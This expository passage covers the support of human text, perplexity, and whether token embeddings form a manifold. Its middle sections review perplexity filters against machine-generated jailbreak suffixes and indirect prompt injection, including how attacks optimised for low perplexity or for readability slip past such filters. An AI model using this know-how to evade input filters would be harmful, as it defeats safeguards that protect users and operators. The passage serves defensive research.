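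A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability, including a token that marks the end of the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) therefore treat a language model as a distribution over all finite strings in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*.

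Standard models use the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each token's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every finite string has positive probability. If each token in a 100-token string has a probability of one in a million, the string's probability is at most 10<sup>−600</sup>, but the string is still in the support. As with digital images, each string is an isolated point, so the support has no boundary. Du and colleagues note that models with sparse output layers are an exception, because they can give a token a probability of exactly zero.

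### The support of human text

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why training discourages zeros. The training loss for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it would be infinite if the model gave zero to a token that then appeared. They describe the result as a mixture:

model probability = λ × human probability + (1 − λ) × smoothing.

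Suppose λ is always at least 0.8 and the smoothing is uniform over 50,000 tokens. A token that nobody would write next then has a model probability of at most 0.2/50,000, or 4 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, so any token above that limit must be in the human support. But a token below the limit could be impossible or just rare. Hewitt and colleagues call the mixture an idealised assumption, and nobody can observe λ.

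Many text generators estimate the support of human text as they generate it. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. This can exclude reasonable words. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 excludes "was".

This rule would be a poor test of inputs. If each token that people write had an independent 3% chance of falling outside its allowed set, only about 5% of human-written 100-token passages would pass. Hewitt and colleagues point out that no allowed set smaller than the whole vocabulary is guaranteed to contain the full support of human text, because a real continuation can be arbitrarily rare.

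The support of human-written text may exclude very little. People mistype, paste passwords and quote corrupted files, and research papers print the strings that attack algorithms produce. "Text nobody would write" therefore usually means text that people write very rarely.

### Distance between texts

The perturbation balls and tubes in earlier sections require a distance measure, and text has no agreed one. Changing one letter turns "the bridge is now safe" into "the bridge is not safe", while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning.

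Researchers limit how much an attack can change an image partly because it is surprising that a model can fail on a picture that looks normal to people. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) argue that this reason does not apply to language models. People do not usually check the inputs to these models, so an attacker gains little by keeping changes invisible. Jain and colleagues propose limiting the attacker's computation instead. This makes attacks comparable but does not define a neighbourhood of a text in which the right answer should stay the same.

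### Three kinds of unusual input

An input to a language model can be unusual in ways that have little in common:

| Unusual input | Example | Can an outside user submit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding vector that matches no token | The point halfway between the vectors for "good" and "bad" | Not through a text interface |
| Token string that people would hardly ever write | A long run of unrelated word fragments and punctuation | Yes |
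| Fluent text with an unusual request | "Write a wedding toast in the form of a tax return" | Yes |

An embedding vector is the list of numbers that replaces a token in the model's first layer. GPT-2's embeddings are 50,257 points in a 768-dimensional space, so almost every point in it matches no token. A text interface looks up each token's vector in the model's table, so it can produce only those vectors. To feed in other vectors, a person needs access to the model's internals, for example by running a copy of an open model. Someone with a copy could also retrain it to stop refusing requests, which, as Jain and colleagues note, makes an adversarial input unnecessary.

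Models that also accept images differ from text-only models because pixel values vary almost continuously. According to Jain and colleagues, researchers were first able to attack language models by gradient descent through these models. Outside users can submit images to them, so the problems with image supports apply here too.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of t tokens, it is

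exp[−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x<sub>&lt;i</sub>)],

where p(xᵢ | x<sub>&lt;i</sub>) is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is 256<sup>1/4</sup> = 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. If a token with probability 1/16,384 replaces the last one, the perplexity rises to 32.

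Perplexity is an average, so a long ordinary text can hide a short strange one. If 180 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 10 and the 20 tokens after them have a perplexity of 1,000, the whole text has a perplexity of only about 16. A windowed filter avoids this by calculating perplexity separately for each short stretch of text.

The average is needed because a text's total probability depends heavily on its length. In this example, the ordinary passage has a probability of 10<sup>−180</sup> and the strange one 10<sup>−60</sup>, so a threshold on total probability would reject the ordinary passage first.

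Perplexity does not track meaning either. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives these GPT-2 perplexities:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

The typo raises perplexity far more than the reversal of meaning does.

### Perplexity filters as support tests

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold, much as image detectors reject pictures with a low density. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tested one on attacks that append an unreadable, machine-generated string to a harmful request. They generated 1,407 such prompts and calculated their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% were above 1,000. The prompts with the lowest perplexity, below 18, ended in a row of 20 exclamation marks,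 which is where the algorithm that generates the strings starts. Alon and Kamfonas did not count these as real attacks. Hardly anyone would write such prompts, but they are easy to predict.

The comparison set contained about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Some had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks, especially short messages containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. All of these are valid inputs. Single-word messages such as "yes" and "continue" had no defined perplexity, probably because there was no earlier token to predict them from.

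The best single threshold was about 1,000, which would also reject "This film is goodd". Alon and Kamfonas warn of a high false-alarm rate but do not report the rate at this threshold. Their F2 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, puts an upper limit on it. The score was 91.6% without the human-written attacks. With 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, that score allows at most about 165 false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts, or 0.6%. Even this rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a 0.6% rate produces about 60 false alarms for each attack.

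Adding prompt length as a second feature removed nearly all the false alarms. The classifier then caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks but none of the 23 human-written ones, whose perplexities resembled those of ordinary text. Length helps because the machine-generated attacks append a long string to a complete request, while ordinary prompts with high perplexity tend to be short. The improvement therefore comes from the way one attack algorithm constructs its prompts, not from a better estimate of the support.

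Jain and colleagues measured much higher false-alarm rates on ordinary instructions than Alon and Kamfonas did. The plain filter rejected an average of 6.3% of these instructions across five models, and the windowed filter rejected 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on the model that calculated the perplexity. The two studies used different thresholds and prompts, and two thirds of Alon and Kamfonas's ordinary prompts came from a single data set, so neither study gives the rate for a real service.

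Jain and colleagues' filters caught practically every attack that was not designed to avoid them. When they also optimised the attack for low perplexity, it became ineffective before it could reliably pass the windowed filter. About 20% of the attacks passed at the highest weight on low perplexity that still left them any effect. Attackers evaded image detectors, by contrast, with only slightly larger changes. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of optimising over discrete text, and caution that better methods might remove it.

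The advantage did not hold for every later attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports an attack that raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 prompts, and the maximum perplexity of only 2. Ordinary prompts varied so much in perplexity that any threshold would have produced many errors. The paper concludes that perplexity filtering is impractical on its own but could be useful alongside other defences.

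### Fluent inputs

Fluent inputs can also cause failures. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, which newer versions have since replaced. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material the model will read, such as an email. The filter worked very well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics may also trigger false alarms, according to the paper. The filter adds almost no computation, because a model can calculate perplexity as part of its normal work.

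Perplexity is still used for narrower kinds of text. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies a perplexity threshold to entries in computer system logs to detect intrusions. It calculates the perplexity of each entry given earlier entries, so an entry that is strange in isolation can be normal in context. Using earlier text as context would also help with a one-word reply such as "yes". The method assumes that attacks produce log entries with unusual vocabulary, syntax or order. This is more plausible for logs, which software writes in a few fixed formats, than for requests from people. However, an intruder whose actions leave ordinary entries would still go undetected.

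A chatbot could not use the human support to identify the requests it should refuse, even if it knew that support perfectly. People write harmful requests in plain language, so these requests are in the support. They are also valid inputs in the sense used earlier, because they have a right answer, which is a refusal. Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of them passed by design.

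### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the manifold assumption on the embedding tables of four open models. Like the dimension estimates for images, their test counts the neighbours within a distance r of each point. On a d-dimensional manifold that does not bend too sharply, this count should grow roughly like r<sup>d</sup>, so a plot of its logarithm against log r should be roughly a straight line with slope d. The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly at the 0.001 level.

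They also tested the weaker hypothesis that the embeddings form a fibre bundle, which allows extra dimensions at short distances. In a long, narrow strip, for example, the count grows like r² until r reaches the edges of the strip, and then like r. The slope may therefore fall as r grows, but the test rejects the hypothesis if the slope rises.

The table shows how many tokens led to a rejection. It also gives the number of manifold rejections expected by chance if every token were regular and the p-values were uncorrected.

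| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Expected by chance | Fibre bundle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 |

Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, in which case the chance column does not apply. But the values they list for individual tokens look uncorrected. For GPT-2, 24 of them lie between 0.0005 and 0.001, where uncorrected tests would produce about 25 by chance. The smallest values are much harder to explain by chance, because the smallest p-value in each model stays below 0.01 even when multiplied by the number of tokens. There is therefore good evidence for at least one irregular token per model, but many of the others may be chance results.

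Robinson and colleagues also argue that the embeddings cannot form a single manifold because their estimated dimension varies so much. For GPT-2 at short distances, the middle half of the estimates ranges from 20 to 531. Such estimates are unreliable in high dimensions, as they are for images. Even if the test rejects the manifold hypothesis, the embeddings could still lie on a manifold that bends more sharply than the test allows. A vocabulary is also finite, like the set of digital images, so the hypothesis can only be about a smooth shape from which we imagine the tokens are sampled.

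### From tokens to whole texts

Robinson and colleagues extend their result to sequences using the lemma that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, then so is Y. They infer that longer inputs cannot permanently smooth out an irregular token space. The lemma is false as stated. In 1959, R. H. Bing described a space that is not a manifold but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Bing's example is unusual, and simpler irregularities, such as a point where two lines cross, do survive in products.

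A second theorem gives conditions under which the irregularities would carry over to a model's output. For Mistral-7B with a 4,096-token input, the output must be at least 97 tokens long to meet them. The theorem applies to "generic" transformers, which means nearly all possible ones in a mathematical sense, so a particular trained model could be an exception. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable responses, but they examined only the embedding tables in their experiments.

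Even a correct lemma would concern the set of all possible token sequences, most of which are gibberish. The texts that people write are a tiny part of that set, and the shape of the whole set does not determine the shape of that part. For example, two crossing lines do not form a manifold, but either line alone does. The test therefore cannot show whether a text is in the human support. An irregular token also doesn't make a prompt invalid, since the irregular tokens listed for GPT-2 include "Disney", "playground" and "efficient".
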